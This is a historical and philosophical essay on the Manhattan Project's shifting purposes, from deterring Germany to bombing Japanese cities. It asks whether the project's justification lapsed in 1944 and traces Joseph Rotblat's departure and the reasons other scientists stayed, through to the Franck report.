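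Late in 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The Americans never intended that aircraft for the European theatre, and Hewlett and Anderson, the Atomic Energy Commission's historians, inferred that Japan was already the primary target. The British Lancaster could have reached Germany from England, and modified Lancasters carried a 22,000-pound bomb, about twice the weight of either atomic bomb, but only the B-29 had the range for the Pacific.

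The choice of the B-29 over the British Lancaster is weaker evidence about the intended target than it looks. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who worked on delivering the bomb, preferred the Lancaster. Its designer, whom he met in Canada in October 1943, assured him that it could carry both bomb designs. Groves was appalled to learn that anyone wanted to use a British plane. In March 1944 he told General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, that the Lancaster had to remain as a reserve, and Arnold insisted on an American aircraft. National pride was therefore enough to rule out the Lancaster, whatever the target. But once the project had only modified B-29s and B-29 crews, an attack on Germany would have required a new plan.

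### How the target became a city

The Truk discussion concerned a naval base, but the bombs the United States eventually dropped were designed to destroy cities. Malloy traces this change to engineering decisions at Los Alamos.

At the same meeting in May 1943, the Military Policy Committee agreed that the best engineer for Los Alamos was a naval officer, Commander William Parsons. As head of the laboratory's ordnance division, he began by studying how to use the bomb against ships. Physicists calculated that a bomb exploding in the air above a fleet would do the ships little damage, though its radiation would kill people up to two-thirds of a mile away. An underwater explosion might damage ships within two miles, but perhaps only within 300 yards in a shallow harbour. By November 1943 Parsons's division was working on five designs, some for use underwater, and was considering a uranium bomb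 that would fit in the space of a torpedo.

In December Oppenheimer said that this was too many and asked Parsons to postpone the underwater work. Parsons resisted briefly, then agreed. An air-burst bomb was the easiest kind to build and so the quickest. By May 1944 he was telling Groves that high-altitude bombing was the only delivery method under consideration, with the height of the explosion chosen to wreck as many "dwellings and factories" as possible.

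A bomb like this works best on light buildings spread over a wide area. The aircraft also had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and from that height a crew could not be sure of hitting anything much smaller than a city. By December 1944 the only question left for Parsons was which Japanese city to bomb first. Hardly anyone in Washington discussed targets between May 1943 and spring 1945. When Stimson and General Marshall discussed them in May 1945, Marshall wanted to begin with a purely military objective such as a large naval installation, but by then the bomb was the wrong kind for such a target.

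Malloy's account better explains why the target was a city than why that city was Japanese. German cities were also large and easy to find, although their heavier buildings would have withstood the blast better. But his evidence does bear on whether the bomb was meant as a deterrent. A state that wants a deterrent can leave targets vague, because it hopes never to attack them. Parsons was working out how to do the most damage with a bomb he expected to drop, and Groves read his reports.

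### The Soviet Union

In his 1985 essay, Rotblat described a dinner in March 1944 at the Los Alamos home of James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. Groves, a guest, said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany.

Rotblat published the remark 41 years later and made clear that he was giving Groves's meaning, not his exact words. By then Groves and Chadwick were both dead and could not confirm or deny it. Rotblat had also spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and the remark suited his argument that the bomb had never really been about Germany. Historians therefore have reason to be cautious about resting anything important on it alone.

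Rotblat's account has some independent support. In 1954 Groves testified at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis. He too had a motive to exaggerate, since in 1954 it was an advantage to have distrusted the Soviet Union early. But he and Rotblat described the same attitude despite having opposite politics and opposite reasons for telling their stories, so Groves probably did make a remark in 1944 like the one Rotblat reported.

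Even if Groves remembered accurately, his recollection would establish only what he thought. He ran the project but did not decide why the country was paying for it, and Roosevelt had approved production in 1942, when it was uncertain whether the Soviet Union would survive. Groves could also have meant only that he ran the project "on that basis" by keeping its secrets from Soviet spies.

The papers of 1944 are better evidence that officials were thinking about the postwar balance of power, and they show that the officials disagreed about it. At the September meeting Roosevelt told Bush that he wanted full exchange with Britain on atomic matters after the war and a strong British Empire. This alarmed Bush, who thought that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, might lead to a very undesirable relationship with Russia. He hoped the Russians would take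 part in open scientific exchange. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, he wrote that he had told Stimson that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". Bush and Conant also tried to interest Stimson in a demonstration of the bomb as part of a plan for international control. Bush's fear that an Anglo-American monopoly would create a Soviet rival is very different from a wish to use the bomb to subdue the Soviet Union.

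The same month, Parsons complained to Groves about a proposal from "high and responsible quarters" to explode the first bomb in an American desert. The explosion was meant to impress foreign observers with America's power to defeat its "future enemies". The proposal's supporters wanted to spare Japanese civilians but still expected the bomb to influence other countries after the war.

Malloy finds that before 1945 official discussion of the bomb's diplomatic effects was almost entirely about the Soviet Union and Britain. When Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April 1945, they concentrated on the bomb's international consequences and did not raise the choice of target. The postwar balance of power was therefore a real and growing purpose for some officials by 1944, but no document comparable to Bush's report of March 1942 gives it as the reason for starting the project.

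### The money

At the meeting in May 1943, Groves told the Military Policy Committee that the project would need about $850 million. Roosevelt had approved plants five months earlier on an estimate of $500 million. The committee agreed not to report the new figure to anyone above it until about August, because the figure was too uncertain.

Concern about the cost grew as Congress began to ask questions. In March 1944 Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, wrote to Stimson that the War Department would be responsible for any waste that an inquiry could have prevented. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if the bomb worked, but that if it failed "they won't investigate anything else". On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism"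 if the project failed.

Makhijani argues that officials were under pressure to show that the bomb had a decisive effect on the war, but their statements support a slightly narrower conclusion. Madigan and Byrnes worried that the bomb might not work, and a successful test might have reassured them. But Parsons thought a test alone would look like a waste, and in his letter to Groves he called the desert proposal a "spectacularly expensive field test". A biographer Makhijani cites says that Byrnes, as Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, wanted to use the bomb quickly to "show results".

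The need to justify the money spent on the bomb cannot have been an original reason for building it. This motive grew stronger with each month of spending, and it did not depend on what Germany was doing.

### Three readings of the evidence

Makhijani thinks the planners assumed early on that Japan would be the target. Besides the Truk minutes, he relies on a memo that Groves sent Stimson on 23 April 1945, stating that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (Makhijani 2025), he makes the stronger claim that Germany had been "de-targeted in May 1943".

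That is too definite. In 1995 Makhijani called the May discussion "a blue-sky exercise", and Bush's talk with Roosevelt in June shows that Bush, a member of the committee, did not regard it as final. Groves wrote his memo two weeks before Germany surrendered, when Japan was the only target left, and he could easily have come to believe that he had always expected this. Makhijani's stronger argument is that he found no plan to use a bomb in Europe, even though in August 1943 the committee expected to have one in time for the fighting there after the invasion of France.

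Malloy agrees that planners concentrated on Japan from May 1943 but thinks senior officials paid little attention to how they would use the bomb. On his account, decisions engineers made for practical reasons had narrowed the choices by the time anyone in Washington considered those choices. This fits Roosevelt's vagueness at Hyde Park better than the idea of a settled policy does.

Wellerstein thinks officials treated the bomb mainly as a deterrent against Germany until early 1944, and that it gradually became a weapon to use first between late 1943 and the end of 1944. He finds the Truk discussion too casual to prove that Japan was always the target. His account explains why fear of Germany runs through the early papers and fades from the later ones, as the intelligence improved.

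Before 1944 American officials certainly feared a German bomb and wanted one of their own because of it, but the word "deterrent" does not easily fit what they wanted. Bush wrote in 1942 about a weapon that might decide the war, and the committee wrote in 1943 about one that would destroy the enemy. Both described a bomb to be used. The country they had in mind changed, as did how urgent the work seemed. On the available evidence, the government never adopted Rotblat's purpose, although Roosevelt may have held something like it in 1939.

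Many of the scientists may not have seen the bomb as a deterrent either. In February 1995 Makhijani told several veterans of the project about the Truk minutes. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed, and said that until Germany surrendered the scientists had been "under the impression that Germany was the first target". Glenn Seaborg remembered it the same way. They were wrong about which country the planners had discussed bombing, but they too had expected the United States to drop the bomb.

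## Whether a project remains justified when its reason has gone

By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany would not build an atomic bomb. For anyone who had wanted an Allied bomb purely as a deterrent, there is a short argument that the work should then have stopped:

1. The work was justified only as a deterrent to a German bomb.
2. There would be no German bomb.
3. Therefore the work was no longer justified.

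This is the argument from lapse, and it is valid. If only deterrence can justify the work, and there is no German bomb to deter, then the work is no longer justified. People who reject this conclusion have to argue that something other than deterrence could justify the work, or that no one could be sure enough that there was no German bomb.

### Motives and justifications

Calling deterrence the "only" reason for the bomb can mean that it was a person's only motive for doing the work or that nothing else could justify the work. Joseph Rotblat was describing his motive when he wrote of the "sole purpose" for which the Allies needed a bomb, in the 1985 passage that Miller reprints. His conclusion, that by late 1944 "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", was also about himself. In the same essay, extracted in the museum's *Rotblat Account*, he added that nobody would expect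 General Groves to wind up the project as soon as Germany was defeated.

Someone whose only reason for working on a bomb has gone should stop or find another reason. But the government should close the project only if no other reason is good enough to justify the work, including the war with Japan and American security after it. Many people on the project would have thought there was such a reason. According to the introduction to Feld's *Why Did We Have to Win It Twice?*, a 1980 interview with a Los Alamos physicist, some argued that a war against fascism demanded the most lethal measures. That argument applied to Japan as well as Germany, whether or not there was a German bomb.

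The government had other purposes for the bomb, which shows that officials would have rejected the claim that only deterring a German bomb justified the project. But they may have been wrong, because a government can want a weapon for reasons that don't justify building it.

### A test for building to deter

The premise that there would be no German bomb claims more certainty than anyone had in 1944. A more realistic version is that a German bomb was very unlikely, and then the question is how unlikely it had to be before the work stopped being worthwhile. As a simple test, building to deter is worth it if

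*p* × *r* × *L* > *M* + *W*.

*p* is the chance of a German bomb, *L* is the harm it would do if nothing opposed it, and *r* is the share of that harm the counter-threat would prevent. On the other side, *M* is the money still to be spent and *W* is the harm of having the weapon in the world.

The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose *L* is 1000, *r* is 0.5 and *W* is 15. Early in the war, *p* is 50 percent and *M* is 5. By late 1944, *p* has fallen to 1 percent, and *M* has fallen to 1 because the government has already paid for most of the work.

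| | Early in the war | Late 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a German bomb (*p*) | 50% | 1% |
| Expected gain from deterrence (*p* × *r* × *L*) | 250 | 5 |
| Cost if only money counts (*M*) | 5 | 1 |
| Cost if the weapon's harm counts too (*M* + *W*) | 20 | 16 |

Early in the war, the gain is so much larger than the cost that nobody needs precise estimates. In late 1944 the answer depends on *W*. An official who counts only money should continue, because a gain of 5 justifies spending another 1, but one who also counts the harm of having the weapon in the world should stop, because the total is then 16.

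Under this test, the justification lapses when *p* falls below the value at which gain equals cost. In the late-1944 example this value is 16 / (0.5 × 1000), or 3.2 percent, but it is only 0.2 percent if money is the only cost counted. Groves and a critic of the project could therefore agree that the chance of a German bomb was 1 percent and still disagree about whether to go on.

People at the time could see that *W* was large. During 1944 Niels Bohr told Rotblat he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Leo Szilard, in a March 1945 memo prepared for Roosevelt and quoted in the CERN Courier, expected the bomb's role in the years after the war to be "far more important" than its use during it. On 25 April Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that one such weapon could destroy a city and that the United States would almost certainly not remain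 the only country able to make it.

*L* and *W* both measure what atomic bombs do to cities, so anyone who puts a much higher value on *L* should also put a higher value on *W*, since more countries would eventually have bombs. If *L* alone is raised to 10,000, the gain at 1 percent is 50 and continuing is worthwhile again, but this assumes that only German bombs are dangerous.

If *r* is zero, building a bomb as a deterrent gains nothing, even if Germany is certain to build one. Underwood reports that Rotblat came close to this view after the war. If he was right, his reason for working on the bomb did not lapse in 1944, because it had never been a good one. The argument from lapse is therefore available only to people who think that deterrence might have worked.

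By late 1944 there was also a practical reason to think *r* was low. Groves expected the first American bomb in early August 1945. The Allies could not have carried out their threat before then, so the threat would have protected London only against a later attack, when Germany was unlikely to still be fighting. Lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the expected gain from 5 to 1, which only just covers the financial cost.

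Stopping would have avoided only the part of *W* that had not already happened. Scientists in several countries already knew a good deal about the bomb, and they would still have known it after the plants closed. But in the example, continuing is worthwhile only if *W* falls below 4, and at the end of 1944 nobody had tested or dropped a bomb. Most of the harm could still be avoided or at least delayed, so the bomb was no longer worth building as a deterrent to Germany.

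### The possibility of a shortcut

In an interview that Underwood quotes, Rotblat said he could see from his first days at Los Alamos that his presence was "not really justified". But he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he went on working for most of 1944.

A shortcut is one way Germany might have got a bomb, so its chance is already part of *p*. The Allies had to judge how likely it was, not rule it out. By December 1944, three unlikely things would all have had to be true for a shortcut to give Germany a bomb. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was one chance in five that an easy method existed. If it did, suppose there was one chance in ten that the Germans had found it without leaving any sign in the papers captured at Strasbourg, and then one in ten that they could turn it into a bomb before the Allied armies arrived. The chance of all three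 is one in 500, or 0.2 percent. That is far below the 3.2 percent the example requires, and no more than break-even if only money counts.

Anyone who justifies the project by a possible German shortcut to a bomb should be able to name the evidence that would change their mind, because otherwise the project need never end. Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945 should have been enough for anyone, since it left no German government to build or use a bomb. The probability of a German bomb, *p*, was then effectively zero. People can reasonably disagree about whether the deterrence rationale lapsed in November 1944 or a few months later, but it had certainly lapsed before the United States had a bomb to test.

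The government also had options between closing the plants and dropping the bomb. It could have kept producing uranium-235 and plutonium as insurance while the Alsos mission finished its search. This would have cost some more money but kept most of the protection against a shortcut. The objection is therefore at most a reason to have a bomb ready, not to drop one on Japan.

### A new reason for the same work

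A project can remain justified after losing its first reason if it has another good one. By April 1945, Groves was giving reasons for the bomb that did not include a German threat.

In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April 1945, Groves (1945) described the bomb's purpose as winning "the present war more quickly", saving American lives and money. He added that the country would be much safer in future if it kept its lead. Rotblat recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they accepted that ending the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives.

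Replacing Germany with Japan changes both sides of the calculation. A deterrent succeeds if nobody drops a bomb, but the plan for Japan was to drop one, so the deaths it would cause count against the project, along with *W*. The gain depends on how much sooner Japan would surrender than under a blockade, ordinary bombing, an invasion or different surrender terms, and not on the chance of a German bomb. Frisch and Peierls's argument therefore gives no reason to attack Japan.

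It matters whether people have argued for a new reason afresh or have adopted it to keep the work going. One test is whether the reason would have been enough to begin the work, at its remaining cost, if Germany had never been a danger. The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre (2014) similarly argues in *War Exit* that a country that can no longer achieve what it went to war for may fight on for a lesser gain only if that gain would have justified going to war. Other tests are whether the new reason's supporters compared it with the alternatives, and whether they could say what would make them give it up. If they support the same work whatever happens, the reason they give is probably not why they support it.

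The case for using the bomb on Japan meets these standards only in part. Officials had been discussing Japanese targets since 1943, so they did not invent the case in late 1944 to rescue the project. But they had never needed it to justify the project by itself, and once they did, they did little to examine it. Bush put off Roosevelt's question about whether to only threaten Japan with the bomb, and by May 1945 the Interim Committee was mainly discussing how to use it.

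The reason may still have been good, since people can adopt a sound argument carelessly. If bombing Japan would have saved far more lives than it took, that was a reason to finish the bomb. But an argument that nobody has seriously tested deserves less confidence, especially when its supporters have already built the factories.

Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, later gave a different reason. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that the scientists had feared the Nazis would be first, but had in fact made sure the United States got there before the Soviet Union. This judgement about the outcome could show that the project was fortunate, but not that the scientists had this reason to continue in 1944. Teller also said that American success had made it clear a bomb was possible, and that the Soviets then took only four more years to build one. If so,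 the project helped bring about the rival bomb it was supposed to get ahead of, and that effect belongs in *W*.

J. Robert Oppenheimer presented the bomb as inevitable when he spoke to the Los Alamos scientists in November 1945, according to the museum's introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*. If someone was going to build one anyway, stopping would have avoided less harm, so *W* should be smaller. But the project would still have needed some benefit to justify the money. Even if the bomb was bound to be built eventually, it did not have to be built during a war, when a government is strongly tempted to use it.

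### Money already spent

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, written on 25 February 1945, Under Secretary Robert Patterson (1945) warned Stimson about trouble in Congress. Patterson helped find the project's funds, which the War Department took from general appropriations for engineering and war production. He reported that the project employed 120,000 people, and that he had told a House subcommittee two weeks earlier that it had cost $1.2 billion. On 24 February he and Groves had met three congressmen, one of whom, Albert Engel, said he would demand an investigation unless he found out more.

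The government could not justify finishing the bomb as a way to avoid wasting the $1.2 billion it had already spent, because that money was gone whatever it did next. Economists call this a sunk cost. A better argument is that finishing would cost little more. This is a real consideration, but the test already includes it, since *M* covers only future spending.

In the example, when *M* falls from 5 to 1, the chance of a German bomb needed to justify the work falls only from 4 percent to 3.2 percent, because most of the cost is *W*, which past spending does not reduce. Finishing was not especially cheap either, since almost a third of the $1.89 billion that the project had cost by the end of 1945 was spent that year.

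Officials also had a personal reason to finish the project. If they cancelled it, they would have to explain the spending to Congress with nothing to show for it. The $1.2 billion was already gone, but they could still avoid having to explain it. Explaining it would have hurt them but not the public, which might have benefited from an inquiry.

The congressmen who met Patterson could ask whether the project was wasteful, but they knew too little about it to ask whether its reason had lapsed. Engel talked about his duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, but most of the discussion was about land, housing and roads. Patterson told the three men that he did not know the nature of the project himself, only that it was the country's most secret and most important. He then advised Stimson to satisfy Engel with a rough breakdown of the construction costs. A few congressional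 leaders knew more from Stimson's briefings in 1944.

### The ethics of ending a war

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in war, where a country's good reasons for starting to fight may later cease to hold. Darrel Moellendorf's *Jus ex Bello* (2008) gave the subject its name, which means roughly "justice in getting out of war". He starts from four traditional conditions for going to war: a just cause, a reasonable likelihood of success, benefits that outweigh the harm, and no peaceful alternative. He argues that a war can meet all four at the start and later become wrong to continue, and that continuing can also become right even if starting the war was wrong.

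Moellendorf distinguishes between judging a war by the facts and judging it by the evidence available, a distinction that helps to date the lapse of the deterrence rationale. Months before Roosevelt approved full-scale production, the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late, so in fact the American production programme never had a German bomb to deter. The available evidence still justified the programme until some time in 1944. Evidence is the fairer standard for judging the people involved, since they could not act on a German decision they did not know about.

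In a later chapter, *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf (2015) argues that when the cause of a war changes, people must judge the other conditions again, because they all depend on the cause. Harm that was worth inflicting for one purpose may not be worth inflicting for another, and the new purpose may be achievable peacefully even if the old one was not. In the same way, an official who had accepted the bomb as a defence against Germany still had to decide whether it was a proportionate and necessary way to defeat Japan.

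David Rodin's *Ending War* (2011) gives an example that complicates the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. Suppose that a war's aims justify at most 1,000 deaths. After 500 people have died with little progress, the generals estimate that winning will take another 700 deaths. If they count only future deaths, they should continue, because 700 is within the limit. But the war would then kill 1,200 people in total, which is more than its aims justify.

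In ordinary planning, past costs cancel out. Moellendorf writes this as a formula in which costs are negative numbers. If *B* is the benefit of finishing, *C*₁ the cost so far and *C*₂ the cost still to come, finishing is rational when *B* + *C*₁ + *C*₂ > *C*₁. Since *C*₁ is on both sides, the condition reduces to *B* + *C*₂ > 0. He accepts this reasoning for prudent spending but not for killing. If each new estimate of deaths starts from zero, the reasoning could permit a country to kill any number of people for the same goal, as long as the next round always looks worthwhile.

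Rodin thinks that ignoring past deaths altogether would be too permissive. He suggests, among other things, demanding much better evidence for continuing, since people who got their first estimate wrong may well be wrong again. The early cost estimates for the Manhattan Project had been far too low, which was a reason to examine later ones closely. But Groves demanded much stricter proof that the German danger was over than that the work was still needed.

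Rodin also compares an army in an unjust war to a squatter who accidentally starts a fire in someone else's house. The squatter should never have been there, but he ought to stay long enough to put the fire out. Expecting an important letter would not give him a right to stay. Likewise, an official's fear of an investigation does not justify continuing a project. The bomb project also had something like a fire, because its scientists had learned how to make a weapon that other countries would probably make too. That gave the United States a responsibility to work for international control. It is less clear whether the country also had to finish the bomb, although Bush and Conant thought a demonstration might help achieve such control.

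In other ways the theory fits the bomb project badly. A war kills people every day it continues, whereas the project had mostly used money and labour before the first bomb fell, so the puzzle about past deaths hardly applies. Stopping a war can also leave people to face massacre or civil war, which is why Moellendorf and Rodin think it may be right to continue one that should never have begun. Once Germany had no prospect of a bomb, closing the plants would not have exposed anyone to a German atomic attack. Setting aside the war with Japan, the bomb project was easier to stop than most wars.

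The end of the German threat removed one argument for having the bomb, but the war with Japan was still going on, and the bomb was a possible weapon in it. Just war theory treats the choice of weapons separately from the decision to keep fighting. Even if the Allies had a just cause for continuing the war, it remained an open question whether they could justify destroying a city to win it.

Moellendorf, Rodin and Fabre also write mainly about what governments should do. Fabre explicitly sets aside individual soldiers' decisions to stop fighting. A government that finds a new reason for a project can order the work to continue, but a scientist who joined for the original reason still has to decide whether the new one is good enough for him.

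## The scientists who left, stayed or objected

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because there was no German bomb to deter. Most of his colleagues carried on, including many who had joined for the same reason he had. In summer 1945, some scientists in Chicago objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, but not to finishing it.

### Rotblat's departure

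Rotblat knew more about Germany than most people at Los Alamos because James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists, confided in him. In the 1989 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat recalled Chadwick telling him that the Germans were building strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. Intelligence officers suspected that Germany would use them to fire radioactive material at London. Chadwick asked Rotblat whether this could work, and Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make nearly enough material.

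By the same account, Chadwick told Rotblat in October 1944 of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat said he wanted to leave. Chadwick disagreed and expected trouble with the Americans, but he took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, who had to approve it.

De Silva showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into the part held by the Soviet army, where he would hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that "within this load of rubbish was a grain of truth". He had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* names as Elspeth Bobbs. He said he was helping her through a difficult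 time and that Chadwick knew of every visit, but the visits broke a security rule.

The agents had listed dates and places for Rotblat's supposed meetings, and he could prove that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, was spying for the Soviet Union at the time, but nobody at Los Alamos suspected him.

De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola. Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that she had been too ill to travel with him when he left Warsaw in August 1939, and that she wrote her last letter to him that December. The cover story was partly true, since he did not know what had happened to her. He learned in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

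Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. On the way he stayed with the Chadwicks in Washington, where Chadwick helped him put a box of research notes and letters on the train to New York. When Rotblat arrived, the box was missing, and he never got it back. Some suspect that de Silva had it seized, but there is no proof. Because of the spying accusation, the United States did not let Rotblat back in until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

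Accounts differ on how hard the security officers pressed Rotblat. When he described the order to keep silent in 1985 and 1989, he did not mention a threat of arrest. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat until a few days before Rotblat's death in 2005, wrote that year in The New York Review of Books that the officers had threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, adds that Rotblat had to promise not to contact his colleagues after he left. The evidence for the threat of arrest is late, but the threat is plausible because Rotblat could not have explained his departure without revealing secret intelligence about Germany.

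### What decided him

Bernstein wrote that Rotblat left because of the papers found at Strasbourg, and presumed that Groves had told Chadwick about them. But Allied troops did not take Strasbourg until late November. When the historian Martin Sherwin objected in 1989 that nobody really knew about Germany before then, Rotblat insisted that his conversation with Chadwick took place in October. Underwood puts it in November.

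October fits the other evidence best. Lamperti dates Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos to 8 December. If the Strasbourg papers had prompted his decision, he would have had only about two weeks to hear the news, ask to leave, answer the spying charges and attend his party. Chadwick also did not need those papers to learn that Germany had no serious bomb project, because British intelligence had reached that conclusion by the end of 1943.

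Rotblat remembered reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book shows that he was in Washington on 25 February, on his way there. Groves's biographer Stan Norris pointed this out in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein 2012). Norris also noted that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after hearing Groves's remark about subduing the Soviets. The remark and Niels Bohr's warnings about an arms race made Rotblat unhappier about the work, but neither was enough to make him leave.

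According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown raised a more serious objection to the usual story in 2012, arguing that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had let him in as an exception, because he did not want scientists taking what they knew home to other countries. In December 1944 this concern led to a quarrel between the American and British governments, when French scientists on the project in Canada wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known communist. Chadwick could avoid further trouble by removing anyone who was not British from his team.

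Chadwick also had a use for Rotblat in Liverpool. Brown quotes a letter in which Chadwick wrote that Rotblat had more experience with the cyclotron than anyone then in England and had brought back a mass of information about American equipment.

These motives explain why Chadwick might have been glad to see Rotblat go, but Rotblat may still have asked to leave. If he asked in October, that was before the quarrel over the French scientists, though the date comes only from Rotblat, who gave it decades later. Rotblat also warned at the start of his 1985 essay that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not make them unimportant. His worry about his wife may have been more than a cover story. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account "but no less noble". Most likely, Rotblat wanted to leave because of the news about Germany, and Chadwick had his own reasons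 to help him.

### Whether anyone else left

Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the several physicists who refused to join the project. Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director of Los Alamos, partly because he was already working on radar and thought the Allies could lose the war without it. He had also opposed bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese air raid near Shanghai, and his wife did not want to move. But he later advised Los Alamos as a consultant.

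Other scientists left Los Alamos for different reasons. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned within weeks in 1943, largely over Groves's security rules. Felix Bloch left to work on radar. Scientists could therefore leave, at least if they were senior and the project was still in its early stages.

It is harder to be sure that nobody else left on moral grounds. Rotblat's reason was not public until 1985. If someone else had accepted the same order to keep silent and never written about it, historians would have no way to know. About half a million people worked on the project at some point, and few of them recorded why they stopped.

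A recollection by Robert Wilson, who led experimental physics at Los Alamos, shows how well the cover story worked. Writing 25 years after the Trinity test, he said that among hundreds of scientists "it might have been expected that at least one would have left", and that he regretted not having done so. Rotblat had left, and according to Brown he had worked in Wilson's own cyclotron group. Even the people Rotblat worked with did not know his real reason for leaving, so his example could not influence them.

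### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat could not discuss his decision to leave with his colleagues once he had made it. He pieced together their reasons for staying from conversations before then and long after the war.

The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to check their calculations, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. That was a bad time to start it, because the government by then had a working weapon and no longer needed the physicists to finish it. The government destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the test.

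Others were willing to wait until the end of the war because they believed the bomb would save many American lives in the war with Japan. In his 1998 interview with the National Security Archive, Rotblat added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed people's minds. He thought war makes people abandon their moral values, and that this probably happened even to Oppenheimer. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

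Rotblat considered all these people a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is a harsh judgement to base on private conversations without a survey. Someone who never raised the subject with him may have been indifferent, but may also have been afraid of the security officers, busy, or convinced that the bomb would shorten the war.

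Those who stayed often described being carried along by the work. Shortly before his death, the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC that, in the race to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, said in the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity* that people had kept going because they were caught up in the machinery and anxious to see it work, not because they understood what the bomb would mean against Japan.

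The difference between Los Alamos and Chicago supports this explanation. By 1944 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems, and Byers notes that its scientists, under less pressure, began discussing the postwar future of atomic energy. At Los Alamos, where people were still struggling with implosion, few asked whether to go on. The two laboratories had recruited similar people, so workload probably explains more than any difference in conscience. Workload was not the only difference, though. Leo Szilard was quick to organise protests at Chicago, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer was very good at dissuading people from protesting.

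### Robert Wilson's meeting

Wilson had a Quaker, pacifist background and had overcome his doubts about the bomb for much the same reason as Rotblat. In the last winter of the war in Europe (people who were there remembered different dates), he called a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", using the laboratory's word for the bomb. According to *American Prometheus*, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer warned Wilson that he might get into trouble with the security officers, but then came and spoke.

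Oppenheimer argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because people had to see how terrible the bomb was before they would do what was needed to control it. Wilson remembered him saying that they had to hurry because the United Nations was due to hold its founding conference in April 1945, and the delegates ought to know about the bomb when they planned the postwar world. If the war ended with the bomb still secret, he said, countries might use it in the next war. Wilson was persuaded and kept working.

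The argument was a good one because it did not depend on a German bomb and took account of the arms race that Bohr feared. But it gave the project a deadline, which it missed. The delegates met in San Francisco on 25 April and signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test, without official knowledge of the bomb. Anyone who had stayed at Los Alamos so that the delegates would know about the bomb had now lost that reason too, but there is no sign that anyone reconsidered.

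Oppenheimer's argument did not require an attack on a city, because a public demonstration could also have shown the world what the bomb did. Wilson often told Oppenheimer that the United States should demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area. The news of Hiroshima left Wilson deeply depressed.

Years later, Wilson could not understand why he had not stopped when Germany surrendered. Stopping "was not in the air", he said. He also wrote that it had not occurred to him then to re-examine his part in the project, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the idea. This is surprising from the man who had called the meeting, but he had accepted a reason there to continue after Germany's defeat, so the defeat may not have seemed to require a new decision.

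### The Franck report

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the Interim Committee, the group advising on how to use the bomb. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Byers finds that Compton apparently did not tell the staff that the committee had agreed the day before to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. The scientists were therefore preparing to argue about a question that the government's advisers had already decided.

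James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the committee's report, which was finished on 11 June. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) expected readers to find it strange that scientists who had started work on a secret weapon did not want it used on the enemy. They explained that they had worked so fast because they feared that Germany could build the bomb and would have no scruples about using it.

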